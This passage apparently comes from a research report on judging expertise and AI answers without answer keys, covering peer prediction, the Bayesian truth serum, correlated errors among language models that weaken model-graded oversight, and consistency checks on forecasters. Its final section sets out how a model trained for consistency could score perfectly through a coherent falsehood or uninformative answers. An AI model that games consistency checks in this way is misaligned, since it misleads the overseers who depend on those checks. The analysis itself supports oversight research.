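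Agreement also failed to identify the judges who got "wicked" cases right, meaning cases where most people are wrong. Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, found that confidence did not help in such cases either. Koriat paired people who had never met and took the more confident person's answer. This usually beat the better individual's own answers, but did worse when most participants were wrong. Koriat attributes this to confidence following how widely others share an answer, not whether it is correct.

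### Telling cases apart consistently

David Weiss and James Shanteau proposed a measure that needs only one judge. They reasoned that an expert should give different answers to cases that differ, and the same answer when the same case comes up again. Their index is a ratio:

index = discrimination / inconsistency

Discrimination is the variance between a judge's answers to different cases, and inconsistency is the variance between repeated answers to the same case. The index is discrimination divided by inconsistency, or B / W in the notation of the intraclass correlation, with repeated answers in place of different reviewers. The table shows the probabilities, in percent, that four analysts gave when each judged three hypotheses twice.

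| | First hypothesis | Second hypothesis | Third hypothesis | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct probability | 20 | 50 | 80 | – |
| Analyst A | 15, 25 | 45, 55 | 75, 85 | 36 |
| Analyst B | 75, 85 | 45, 55 | 15, 25 | 36 |
| Analyst C | 10, 30 | 40, 60 | 70, 90 | 9 |
| Analyst D | 45, 55 | 45, 55 | 45, 55 | 0 |

Analyst A's averages for the three hypotheses are 20, 50 and 80, which have a variance of 900. With two answers per hypothesis, B is 2 × 900 = 1,800. Each pair of answers has a variance of 50, so the index is 1,800 / 50 = 36.

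Combining the two properties identifies a judge who would pass a test of repeat reliability alone. Analyst D's judgments are as repeatable as Analyst A's, but D scores 0 because D treats every hypothesis alike. However, Analyst B gets everything backwards and still scores as well as Analyst A. Analyst C is right on average but less consistent, and scores only a quarter as much as Analyst B.

Weiss and Shanteau regarded discrimination and consistency as necessary but not sufficient for expertise. A judge can score high on their index by consistently applying a useless rule. For example, an analyst who graded informants by the neatness of their handwriting might give them very different grades, and give each the same grade a month later. The index is therefore more useful for ruling out non-experts than for identifying experts.

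### Paying for honest answers

All these methods assume that people report what they think. If an agency promoted analysts for agreeing with their colleagues, some would start reporting what they expected their colleagues to say. Economists have designed scoring schemes that reward honesty even when nobody can check the answer.

Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced one such scheme, peer prediction, in 2005. It uses each person's report to forecast another person's report, then scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule. Suppose half the documents in a batch are forged and each analyst independently reaches the right conclusion 80 percent of the time. An analyst who thinks a document is genuine should expect a colleague to report "genuine" with probability .8 × .8 + .2 × .2 = .68, while an analyst who thinks it is forged should expect that report with probability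 .32. The scheme uses these probabilities as the forecasts for analysts who report "genuine" and "forged" respectively. Under the Brier score, an analyst who thinks the document is genuine can expect a penalty of .22 for saying so and .35 for saying "forged".

Honesty is guaranteed to be each analyst's best choice only if the others are honest. Game theorists call this an equilibrium, and there can be others. If both analysts say "genuine" every time without reading anything, each gets a penalty of only (1 − .68)² = .10. They would also do better by checking the letterhead, which they would always read the same way, than by studying the text and sometimes disagreeing. To set the scores, the designer must know how strongly one analyst's opinion predicts another's.

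The Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist Dražen Prelec published in 2004, does not require that knowledge. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of the group will give each answer. An answer then earns an information score:

information score = ln(actual share / predicted share)

The predicted share is an average (the geometric mean) of everyone's predictions. Suppose 30 percent of a large group call a document forged, but the group had predicted 20 percent. "Forged" then scores ln(.30 / .20) = .41. The other 70 percent call it genuine, but the group had predicted 80 percent, so "genuine" scores ln(.70 / .80) = −.13. A second score rewards accurate predictions.

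The scheme works because people reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Someone who believes the document is forged expects that opinion to be more common than other people predict, and so expects "forged" to earn the higher score. Prelec proved that in a large group whose members start from the same assumptions, answering honestly is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected information score.

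"Truthful" here means sincere. Suppose a forgery is so good that 90 percent of the analysts honestly think it genuine, and the group predicted that 85 percent would. Those analysts score ln(.90 / .85) = .06, and the 10 percent who correctly call it forged score ln(.10 / .15) = −.41. The scheme works as designed, since nobody gained by lying, but it gives the mistaken analysts the higher score.

If the group had predicted that only 5 percent would say "forged", that answer would have scored .69. Kurvers and colleagues point to a later method from Prelec's group that uses this pattern to solve wicked cases, by choosing the answer that is more popular than people predicted. It can succeed when a minority knows the truth and knows that most people will miss it. In early 1989 the Lockerbie bombing investigators had not yet identified the timer fragment, so there may have been no such minority.

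Tianyi Qiu, Micah Carroll and Cameron Allen have adapted peer prediction to language models. They score a model's answer by how much it helps a second model predict a third model's answer to the same question. In one experiment, they used these scores as rewards to retrain a model that earlier training had made less truthful. It regained most of the lost truthfulness, although the model that supplied the rewards was about one-sixtieth its size. A falsehood that all the models had learned from the same training data would still help predict their answers, so the method is less reliable when models share mistakes.

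### Language models that make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice tests to measure how often two models that both answered a question wrong chose the same wrong answer. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and four options per question, they did so 60 percent of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would have produced 33 percent. On the other, with 349 models and up to ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

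Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same underlying design shared more mistakes. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even after the researchers adjusted for company, design and size. One pair of models from different companies gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, and the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them. A panel of models from several companies may therefore be less independent than it looks.

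Agreement is much weaker evidence of accuracy when analysts share mistakes. Suppose two models each answer 80 percent of a set of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent, they both give the right answer to 64 percent of the questions and the same wrong answer to 1.3 percent, so an answer they agree on is right 98 percent of the time. Suppose instead that they are both wrong on 15 percent of the questions and choose the same wrong answer on 60 percent of those. They then both give the right answer to 75 percent of the questions and the same wrong answer to 9 percent, so an answer they agree on is right 89 percent of the time and wrong about five times as often as with independent errors.

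Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes grow more alike as their accuracy rises. This held across 130 models, even though the researchers compared each model only with those of other developers. Like kappa, their measure of similarity subtracts the agreement expected by chance. Two accurate models will often agree because both are right, so the chance level depends on their accuracy. For two models that are right 80 percent of the time on four-option questions, the chance level is .8 × .8 + .2 × .2 / 3 = .65. The measure also uses the probabilities a model assigns to each option, so a model split 51 to 49 counts as similar to one split 49 to 51.

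Some of this trend may come from faulty answer keys. If the key to a question is wrong, two models that both answer correctly are counted as sharing a mistake, and such questions make up a larger share of the apparent errors of very accurate models. Both studies predate the strongest models of 2026, so the exact rates may have changed. With either method, researchers have to know the right answers to identify a shared mistake. For questions that nobody can check, they can only assume that errors overlap to a similar degree.

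Shared mistakes also distort the scores when one model grades another. A grader without an answer key accepts wrong answers that match its own and rejects right answers to questions it gets wrong. Kim and colleagues found that model graders overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. This makes it harder to use today's models to check better ones.

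Goel and colleagues had nine models grade the answers of 39 others. One grader, Qwen2.5-72B, judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71 percent of the time and a large Llama model 67 percent. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, scored against an answer key, the Llama model got 51 percent right and the Qwen model 41 percent. In general, graders gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers adjusted for the accuracy of the graded model, with correlations between .35 and .65.

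### Agreement with experts as a test of AI judgment

Some questions, such as which of two research proposals is better, have no answer key, so researchers often test an AI system by its agreement with human experts. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with an expert's preference in 60 percent of pairs, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other human researchers and 50 percent for guessing.

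A language model had written all the proposals. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers per proposal. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. At first, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of a colleague outside the discussion pair only 53 percent of the time, hardly better than chance. The match rose to 68 percent for judgments in which a researcher was still strongly confident after discussion. Baig and colleagues kept only these judgments, and only when the researcher's scores for the two proposals differed by at least two points.

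The 77 percent figure therefore describes clear preferences held by confident people, not how often experts agree about proposals in general. Given Koriat's finding, selecting confident judgments may also select popular ones, whether or not they are right. Each label came from a single researcher, and one person supplied 38 of the 92 labels.

For many pairs, no other researcher had scored both proposals. For those pairs, Baig and colleagues compared one person's score for the first proposal with another person's score for the second, which they think slightly underestimates agreement. On the 50 pairs where someone else had scored both, agreement was 83 percent. The models' scores are also uncertain by about 10 points either way, too much to rank the models reliably, and even Fable 5 was only narrowly above chance.

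Nobody carried out the proposals, so the study did not measure whether the researchers or the models picked the better ones. Estimates of their accuracy depend heavily on assumptions. If the researchers are equally accurate and make independent errors, the formula from the three-judge example converts their 77 percent agreement into an edge of √.54 = .73 and an accuracy of 87 percent. A model that always picked the better proposal would then match 87 percent of the labels, and Fable 5's 60 percent would imply an accuracy of 64 percent. But if the researchers agreed only because they followed a fashion unrelated to quality, a perfect model would match half the labels, the same as if it had guessed.

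Even under the favourable assumptions, then, a model can exceed the human figure. *TasteBench* (2026) tested whether models could predict which of two food products a consumer panel would rate higher. The median panelist matched the rest of the panel's average ranking for 65 percent of pairs, and the best model for 66 percent. The ceiling, estimated from how well the panel's average ranking would reproduce itself, was about 82.5 percent. A model can match the panel better than a typical member does because each person's ratings contain noise that averaging reduces. For food, the researchers want to predict the panel's opinion, so agreement is the right measure.

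Only some disagreements over research proposals are about facts. Baig and colleagues recorded researchers' discussions and classified the reasons they disagreed. In 17 percent of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9 percent one did not know of relevant earlier work. Another 23 percent came from different expectations about what experiments would find, which the experiments could settle. But 21 percent came from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently, and these disagreements may have no correct answer.

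The experts also had little time, roughly 10 minutes per proposal including discussion, according to a commenter on the forum post about *TASTE*. The study's timetable supports this estimate, with 90 minutes of reading and 60 of discussion for every 15 proposals. More careful study might have changed both the experts' labels and how much they agreed.

A high match rate would still be useful to a laboratory that wanted a model to stand in for its researchers' first impressions. The test can also uncover specific faults. Fable 5 matched 69 percent of the labels when the two proposals answered different questions. It did much worse on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question, apparently because models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered it, although they were instructed not to. Hiding the question raised models' scores on those pairs by 17 percentage points.

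*IdeaTaste* (2026) measures how well models anticipate which problems and methods a field's researchers later pursue, but it explicitly does not treat a match as proof of quality. A proposal that matches nothing might be a good idea that the field overlooked, so experts compared the models' unmatched proposals with unmatched papers by people, without knowing who had written each. They judged the models' proposals less feasible and less likely to succeed. This makes it less likely that the models' proposals went unmatched merely because models and researchers have different preferences, but the evidence still rests on expert opinion.

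When experiments produce a score, researchers don't have to rely on opinion. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight open-ended AI research problems and measured how much computing each needed to reach a given result. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt. The test covers designing experiments and interpreting their results, but not choosing which problem to work on. As Baig and colleagues point out, much AI safety research concerns risks from systems that do not yet exist, and there is no such score for that work.

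## Consistency checks on language models

When people cannot grade an AI system's answers, they can still run a consistency check, which means asking it logically related questions and looking for answers that cannot all be right. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed this test for systems that outperform people, whose individual decisions nobody is qualified to correct. In their example, a model that gives Argentina a 50 percent chance of winning the 2026 football World Cup should give it at least a 50 percent chance of getting through the group stage. If it gives 40 percent instead, at least one of the two answers is wrong, although the check does not show which.

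### The first tests: chess, forecasts and bail

Fluri and colleagues started with chess, where computers have long been stronger than any person. The engine Leela Chess Zero rates a position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). An amateur cannot improve on its ratings, but knows that a position's value stays the same after a player makes the only legal move. Rotating the board also leaves the value unchanged if there are no pawns and castling is impossible.

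Leela was usually consistent. Across 400,000 positions, making a forced move changed the rating by more than 0.25 in only 0.05 percent of cases. Rotating or reflecting 200,000 artificial positions without pawns did so in 0.6 percent. Some failures were severe. In one position from a master-level game, Leela recommended a move for Black, but its estimate of Black's winning chances fell from 68 percent to 0 after the move was made. Using more computation on each position reduced the number of failures, but eight times as much computation reduced it only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A program that searched for positions where Leela was inconsistent found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling.

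To test forecasting, the researchers asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 about events that had not yet happened. The table shows how often each model's inconsistency score exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| A claim and its negation sum to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question does not change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Forecasts of records and running totals never go backwards | 42.0% | 16.0% |
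| Bayes' theorem | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 was much more consistent on the first three checks. The last row looks worse partly because the researchers scored it using the square root of the difference between two products that should be equal. A difference of .04 was therefore enough to exceed the threshold, compared with .20 for negation.

The third domain was law. The researchers asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects and to altered versions of the same suspects with better or worse criminal records. In 78 cases (5 percent), the model denied bail to the suspect but granted it to a version with a worse record. A model that denied bail to everyone would pass this test, so passing it does not show that a model's decisions are fair.

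Later models have continued to fail such checks. *From Prompts to Posteriors* lists contradictory forecasts by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, including these on subjects that intelligence analysts follow:

| First question | Answer | Second question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will China blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026? | 35% | Will it not do so? | 88% |
| Will Russia control at least 70 percent of Donbass at the end of October 2026? | 60% | Will it control at least 75 percent? | 80% |
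| Will direct conflict between India and Pakistan cause at least 1,000 deaths before 2027? | 3% | Will the death toll reach four figures? | 10% |

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) presents these as examples of failures, so they do not show how common such failures are.

### Do consistent models forecast better?

The forecasts in the 2023 study had not resolved, so nobody could tell whether the more consistent model was also more accurate. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used questions that resolved between May and August 2024, after the training data of the models they tested had ended. Their system works as follows:

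1. Collect questions with known outcomes. The researchers took 242 from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and used 1,000 that a language model had written from news articles.
2. Have a language model write logically related questions, such as the negation of a question or a combination of two. For combinations, choose pairs of questions that are relevant to each other.
3. Have a language model discard sets whose questions do not have the intended logical relation.
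4. Ask the forecasting model each question separately.
5. Score how far the answers in each set contradict each other.

The main score is a form of guaranteed betting profit, but the opponent trades with a market maker whose payments follow the logarithmic scoring rule. It therefore equals the improvement in the total logarithmic score that a repaired forecast can guarantee. If a model gives a claim a probability of p and its negation q, the score is

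profit = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

Answers of .50 and .60 score .01, which the researchers chose as the threshold for failing a check. Answers of .89 and .01 score .057, although the sum of each pair differs from 1 by .10. The second score is higher because the logarithmic rule gives more weight to small differences in probability near 0 and 1.

The next table shows the correlation between models' inconsistency scores and their Brier scores. A positive correlation means that more consistent models tended to be more accurate. The last row uses models' error rates on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, instead of inconsistency scores.

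| Measure | Forecasting sites | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | .92 | .71 |
| Limits on P(A and B) | .68 | .54 |
| Negation | .60 | −.36 |
| Limits on P(A or B) | .14 | −.24 |
| All ten checks combined | .62 | .49 |
| Errors on MMLU | .55 | .38 |

The combined checks predicted accuracy only slightly better than the exam did. A second inconsistency score, based on how far the answers depart from what random simulation would produce, predicted accuracy better, with correlations of .85 and .66. These correlations are imprecise because they come from only eight models, with and without step-by-step reasoning. The researchers also left out forecasters that scored worse than .25. They acknowledge that part of the correlation may arise because more capable models are both more consistent and better at forecasting.

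Paleka and colleagues also built a forecaster that answers related questions along with the original, repairs the answers to make them consistent, and returns the repaired answer to the original question. Repair made the forecaster more consistent on the checks used for it, but did not reliably improve its accuracy or its consistency on other checks. The theorem about repair does not guarantee better accuracy here, because it covers only the total score for a set of answers and this forecaster returns just one of them. Similarly, when Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, its failure rate fell from 10.9 to 2.9 percent on negation but rose from 12.5 to 17.3 percent on rewording.

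*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) describes a newer method that uses the model's written reasoning as well as its probabilities. The method generates a cluster of related questions, collects the model's answer and reasoning for each, and reconciles them jointly. The reasoning might show, for example, that the model overlooked a fact in one forecast that it relied on in another, whereas a repair by arithmetic alone would settle on a compromise between the two probabilities.

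### Fifteen models and 100 stock-days

Andrews and Sarkar checked every logical relation within a fixed set of questions and compared 15 models. They drew 100 stock-date pairs from August to December 2025. Each model saw the stock's previous 60 daily returns, but not its name, and forecast the next day's return. The researchers divided possible returns into four ranges, which can be combined into 14 events that are neither certain nor impossible. They asked about each event in a separate session and measured incoherence by the profit an opponent could guarantee per unit staked.

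The average profit ranged from .0021 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to .1994 for Mistral Small 3.2, a roughly hundredfold difference. Average Brier scores ranged only from .197 to .216. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in coherence but only 32 in accuracy. The coherence and accuracy rankings were nevertheless very similar, with a rank correlation of .91.

The narrow range of Brier scores reflects how hard it is to predict a stock's next-day return. If scaled returns followed a normal distribution, a forecaster who knew only that would average about .205 on these 14 events, near the middle of the models' range. The better models may therefore have scored well mainly by avoiding unreasonable answers rather than by knowing more about stocks. Incoherence also raises the Brier score directly. For Mistral Small 3.2, repairing the answers would lower the average Brier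 score by at least .1994² / 14 = .003, about a sixth of the range across all 15 models. Some models may also have seen the outcomes in training, which would improve their accuracy scores.

In one test of GPT-OSS-120B, Andrews and Sarkar added a note from the person asking that should not affect the forecast. Some notes raised incoherence about tenfold. The largest increases came from notes saying that the person's gut feeling was around 70 percent or that the person felt optimistic. Even mentioning a cup of coffee or a phone battery at 70 percent made the answers significantly less coherent. A model that passes a coherence test on prompts without such notes may be much less coherent in ordinary conversation.

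Telling the model how often past returns had fallen in each range made it more coherent, but instructions on how to use those frequencies made it less coherent, and so did a news headline about the company. Random variation was not the main cause of the incoherence, because 95 percent of the answers were identical in all five repetitions. When the researchers asked about all 14 events in one prompt, nearly all the incoherence disappeared. People are also more coherent when related questions are asked together.

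Answers were less coherent when the questions were more closely linked by logic. Adding questions about two stocks together, such as whether both would fall sharply, raised the guaranteed profit by .0024. More questions give an opponent more chances to find a contradiction, so another comparison used sets of eight questions that differed only in how closely they were linked. In a linked set, four joint events covered every way in which stock A could land in one range, so their probabilities had to add up to the probability of that range. In the other sets, the joint events belonged to different ranges, and their probabilities had no required sum. The guaranteed profit was higher for the linked sets, by .001 for two stocks and by .002 for two days.

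### Separating noise from contradiction

Stock returns have no known correct probability, so Andrews and Sarkar had to score accuracy by outcomes. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven recent models problems with exact answers. Each problem involves a latent variable, meaning a fact that the model has to infer from the evidence. In one, several news outlets report on whether a textile plant will close. Careful outlets are right 85 percent of the time and careless ones 55 percent, and the model sees how accurate each outlet has been in the past. The correct probabilities are:

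- .307 that the plant will close
- .258 that one of the outlets, the *Gazette*, is careful
- .114 that the plant will close if the *Gazette* is careful
- .374 that it will close if the *Gazette* is careless

Potash asked for each probability in a separate call, then compared the model's direct answer with the probability calculated from its other answers by the rule of total probability. The gap is measured in log-odds, where .10 is about 2.5 percentage points for probabilities near 50 percent. For example, if the other answers gave .258 × .114 + .742 × .374 = .307 and the direct answer was .35, the gap would be .20.

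A gap can arise because the model's answers change with the wording of the question or because its judgments contradict each other however one asks. To separate these causes, Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings. If the gaps for one question are .6, 0 and −.6, they average to zero and the model is merely unstable. If they are .3, .3 and .3, the contradiction is persistent. Rewording noise is the typical spread of the three gaps around their average, and the persistent gap is estimated by

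persistent gap² = average of (mean gap over three wordings)² − noise² / 3

The subtraction is necessary because averaging three noisy values leaves a third of the noise variance. Without it, a perfectly coherent model with noise of .50 would appear to have a persistent gap of .29.

The table shows the results in log-odds, except for the last column, which gives each model's rank correlation between gap size and the error of the direct answer.

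| Model | Mean gap | Rewording noise | Persistent gap | Mean error | Correlation of gap and error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | .08 | .16 | .08 | .34 | .62 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | .12 | .34 | .00 | .38 | .50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | .15 | .30 | .27 | .37 | .53 |
| Grok 4.7 | .21 | .51 | .21 | .47 | .57 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | .26 | .50 | .28 | .73 | .49 |
| GLM 5.3 | .26 | .53 | .11 | .41 | .55 |
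| Claude Haiku 5.5 | .37 | .64 | .35 | .50 | .40 |

Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 have the same mean gap, but apparently for different reasons. Averaging answers to several wordings of a question would remove most of GLM's inconsistency but leave much of Gemini's. These estimates are uncertain, though. The 95 percent interval for the gap that persists across wordings is .10 to .40 for Gemini and 0 to .25 for GLM. For most models, the direction of this persistent gap varied from question to question, so no fixed correction would remove it.

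Checking only that probabilities sum to 1 would have missed these problems, because every model's probabilities for the possible states of the latent variable typically summed to within .02 of 1. Longer reasoning did not improve coherence. DeepSeek used about 16,900 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning per answer and GPT-6.1 Sol about 400, yet GPT-6.1 Sol was at least as coherent. When different wordings of the same question led a model to reason for longer, its answers were no more coherent.

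### Why part of the correlation is forced

In all seven models, larger gaps went with larger errors. Potash points out that this must happen to some extent, because

gap ≤ error of the direct answer + error of the recombined answer

Suppose the correct probability is .50, the direct answer is .60 and the recombined answer is .40. In log-odds, each answer is wrong by .41, in opposite directions, and the gap between them is .81. Even when the correct probability is unknown, a gap of .81 shows that the sizes of the two errors add up to at least .81. But if both answers are .80, the gap is zero even though each is wrong by 1.39.

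Much of the correlation between the size of the gap and the size of the direct answer's error can arise simply because that error is part of the gap. If the errors of the two answers are independent and normally distributed with the same spread, the correlation is .46. Potash's rank correlations of .40 to .62 are not much different. They show that a large gap is a useful warning about a particular answer, but they are weak evidence that coherence reflects knowledge.

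The warning also does not show which answer to distrust. When Gemini's gap exceeded .50, the recombined answer was closer to the truth 64 percent of the time, compared with only 28 percent for Claude Haiku 5.5.

### Errors that pass the checks

GPT-6.1 Sol had a mean gap of .08 and a mean error of .34. Its gap was 78 percent smaller than Claude Haiku 5.5's, but its error was only 32 percent smaller. As models improve, the gap can therefore shrink much faster than the error, which makes it less useful as a warning sign.

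Potash's figures for individual questions show the same problem. Gemini's gap exceeded .50 on 25 of 130 questions, which accounted for about 44 percent of its total error. GPT-6.1 Sol's gap exceeded .50 on two questions, which accounted for about 3 percent of its error. More than half of GPT-6.1 Sol's error came from the 94 questions on which its gap was .10 or less. A reviewer who rechecked only the answers with gaps above .50 would find much of Gemini's error but almost none of GPT-6.1 Sol's.

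Some of this remaining error comes from vague wording in the problems rather than from faulty reasoning. Some problems describe frequencies in words such as "usually", and Potash scored the answers against the hidden numbers behind those words. A model that takes "usually" to mean 70 percent when the hidden number is 85 percent will be wrong even if it reasons well and consistently. Across all the models, the direct answers had a mean error of .69 on these problems, compared with .09 on those that stated every number.

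Models also make consistent mistakes on other kinds of questions. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance questions, many of them from professional exams. They changed each question in up to ten ways, such as rewording it, translating it or reordering the options. They then compared the consistency of the model's answers with the correctness of its original answer.

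| Answers | Right | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent (.80 or higher) | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Less consistent | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |

Inconsistent answers were nearly six times as likely to be wrong as consistent ones, so the check is informative. Yet 60 percent of the wrong answers were consistent, mainly because about 90 percent of all answers were. For 78 percent of these consistent wrong answers, the model gave the same answer to every version of the question. Requiring perfect consistency hardly reduced the number of wrong answers that passed the check. The two models also shared more of these wrong answers than chance would predict, so comparing the models would not catch all of these mistakes.

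### Incoherence that comes from the readout

Because a language model does not contain a single probability for a claim, researchers have to extract one, and their method affects how coherent the model appears. Two studies from September 2026 show this with typed-decision models, which return probabilities for a fixed set of options instead of writing text.

Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, compared one of them, Jev, from the company TypeSafe, with the general-purpose model Qwen3.8-27B. Each of their 160 items had three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. For example, a statement might follow from a passage, contradict it or do neither. They asked whether each label applied and, separately, whether it did not. This produced 480 pairs of answers, and the two probabilities in each pair should sum to 1.

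The researchers compared the probabilities that Qwen assigned to "yes" and "no" as the first word of its reply. They also asked the model to write down a probability.

| System | Average distance from 1 | Average sum | "Yes" to both | "No" to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | .064 | 1.05 | 31 | 1 |
| Qwen, first word | .293 | .74 | 4 | 196 |
| Qwen, written probability | .122 | 1.05 | 47 | 10 |

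The two readouts of Qwen used the same model and questions but erred in opposite directions. Judged by its first word, Qwen often rejected both a statement and its negation, whereas in writing it more often accepted both. Li and colleagues conclude that the incoherence comes partly from the readout rather than from the model's underlying judgment. Jev did best on this check, but its probabilities for the three separate labels summed to 1.14 on average. Support theory describes the same kind of excess above 1 in people.

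A readout can also hide incoherence. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) compared one model's confidence in its answers to two-step questions with its confidence when it was given the first step. Knowing the first step makes a question easier, so confidence should not fall. Measured by how often the model repeated an answer in 16 attempts, confidence fell in 31 percent of cases. Confidence that the model stated in words broke the rule far less often, because it was almost always close to 100 percent. Near-certain answers also satisfy the multiplication rule, since 1 × 1 = 1. But the model was also nearly certain of different answers to the same question, so its stated confidences in them, which should add up to 1, missed that total by about 5 on average.

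The structure of a question can also change the probabilities a model gives. Joy (2026), in *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, had Jev and another typed-decision model, Laya, classify short texts both by choosing directly among all the specific categories and by choosing a broad category and then a specific one within it. For 1,000 customer requests with 150 specific categories, an average of 35 percent of Jev's probability and 59 percent of Laya's would have had to move between broad categories for the two methods to match.

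Choosing a broad category first lowered Jev's accuracy from 91 to 68 percent but raised Laya's from 23 to 44 percent. In one case, a customer asked for help paying an electricity bill. When Jev chose a specific category directly, it selected the correct one, "pay bill", with full confidence. When it had to choose a broad category first, it rated "utility" above "banking", where the dataset files bill payments. The two answers contradicted each other because of an ambiguous label, even though Jev had identified the request correctly. Joy's results suggest that developers should test the exact sequence of questions their application uses, because neither approach is always more accurate.

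### From questions people can check to questions they cannot

All this evidence about accuracy comes from questions with known answers, such as resolved forecasts, past stock returns, exam questions and invented problems. Anyone who uses consistency to judge answers that nobody can check has to assume that consistency and accuracy are related in the same way for those answers. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) argues that, without known answers, one can establish only logical consistency.

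General capability may explain much of the relationship between consistency and accuracy. A more capable model reasons more carefully, which makes it more consistent, and knows more, which makes it more accurate. When a question can't be checked, greater capability may improve only its consistency. For example, a highly capable model trained on the reports about Flight 103 available in early 1989 might have given perfectly coherent probabilities for who planted the bomb, who sponsored the attack and every combination of the two, but it would have lacked the evidence of the timer fragment, which later pointed to Libya.

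Chess engines that already outperform people offer a limited test of whether consistency tracks performance. One engine, Leela, became more consistent as it used more computation and played better. But when Fluri and colleagues also tested another engine, Stockfish, they concluded that the consistency of superhuman systems with different designs does not necessarily correlate with standard measures of performance. Consistency may therefore not help in choosing between two systems, even if it increases as one system improves.

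Even among questions with known answers, the relationship may not carry over from one subject to another. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) measures whether a model's starting probability predicts how its reasoning will change that probability. It should not, because a rational forecaster who expects to reach .90 after further thought should already say .90. The score is the slope of the change against the starting probability. A slope of .10 means a model starting at .80 will tend to move up by .05 more than one starting at .30, regardless of the evidence.

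In forecasting, models with larger scores had worse Brier scores. In a second task, models predicted whether a conference would accept a paper, and He and colleagues acknowledge that they did not demonstrate the same relationship there. They suspect that the conference's decisions were too noisy to serve as correct answers. They may be right, but it is still unknown whether the score predicts good judgment about papers. Violations averaged .086 in this task, compared with .037 in forecasting and .103 for questions of value, which had no answer key.

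Zhang and colleagues recommend checking a small sample of answers by hand before relying on consistency in a new field, to find out how many consistent answers are wrong. An agency could do this for questions that an expert can settle with enough time. For the rest, it would have to sample easier or older questions and assume that consistent answers to the hard ones are wrong about as often.

Some questions that nobody can check today will eventually have known answers. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B to forecast stock returns two, five and ten years ahead and found guaranteed profits of .007 to .008, but nobody can measure the accuracy of those forecasts yet. Paleka and colleagues released 3,000 consistency checks built from 900 questions that resolve by 2028. Once the answers are known, researchers can test whether the models that were most consistent in advance were also the most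 accurate over several years. They still won't be able to run this test on questions that may never have an agreed answer, such as who bombed Flight 103.

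## When models are trained to be consistent

Language models' inconsistent answers are more often wrong than their consistent ones, so a developer might train a model to be more consistent, or release the most consistent of several versions. Developers can do both even for questions whose answers nobody can check. But a score can stop tracking quality once people optimize for it (Goodhart's law), and Paleka and colleagues warn that this could happen to consistency.

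### Ways to score perfectly

Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of .70 and its negation .60, and the claim is true. Training penalizes the squared difference between the sum of the two answers and 1, which is .09. The model can reduce this penalty to zero in several ways:

| What the model does | Claim | Negation | Training penalty | Total Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | .70 | .60 | .09 | .45 |
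| Finds the truth | .95 | .05 | 0 | .005 |
| Adopts a coherent falsehood | .05 | .95 | 0 | 1.805 |
| Gives an uninformative answer | .50 | .50 | 0 | .50 |
| Subtracts its first answer from 1 | .70 | .30 | 0 | .18 |

Subtraction improves the Brier score here because the claim is true. If the claim were false, subtraction would raise the total score from .65 to .98, which is worse. Moving to the nearest coherent pair, .55 and .45, would lower the total whether the claim was true or false, but the training penalty is zero for every coherent pair, so it does not steer the model toward that one.

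Adding more kinds of checks rules out some of these responses. A forecaster that answers .5 to everything passes seven of the ten checks in Paleka and colleagues' benchmark, including negation and rewording. It fails one check that adds the probabilities of exclusive events and two that multiply conditional probabilities. By the benchmark's main score, the two multiplication checks also predicted accuracy best. Paleka and colleagues expect that it would be hard for a forecaster to pass many different checks without a consistent model of the world, but a forecaster whose model is consistent and false can still pass all ten.

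### Contrast-consistent search

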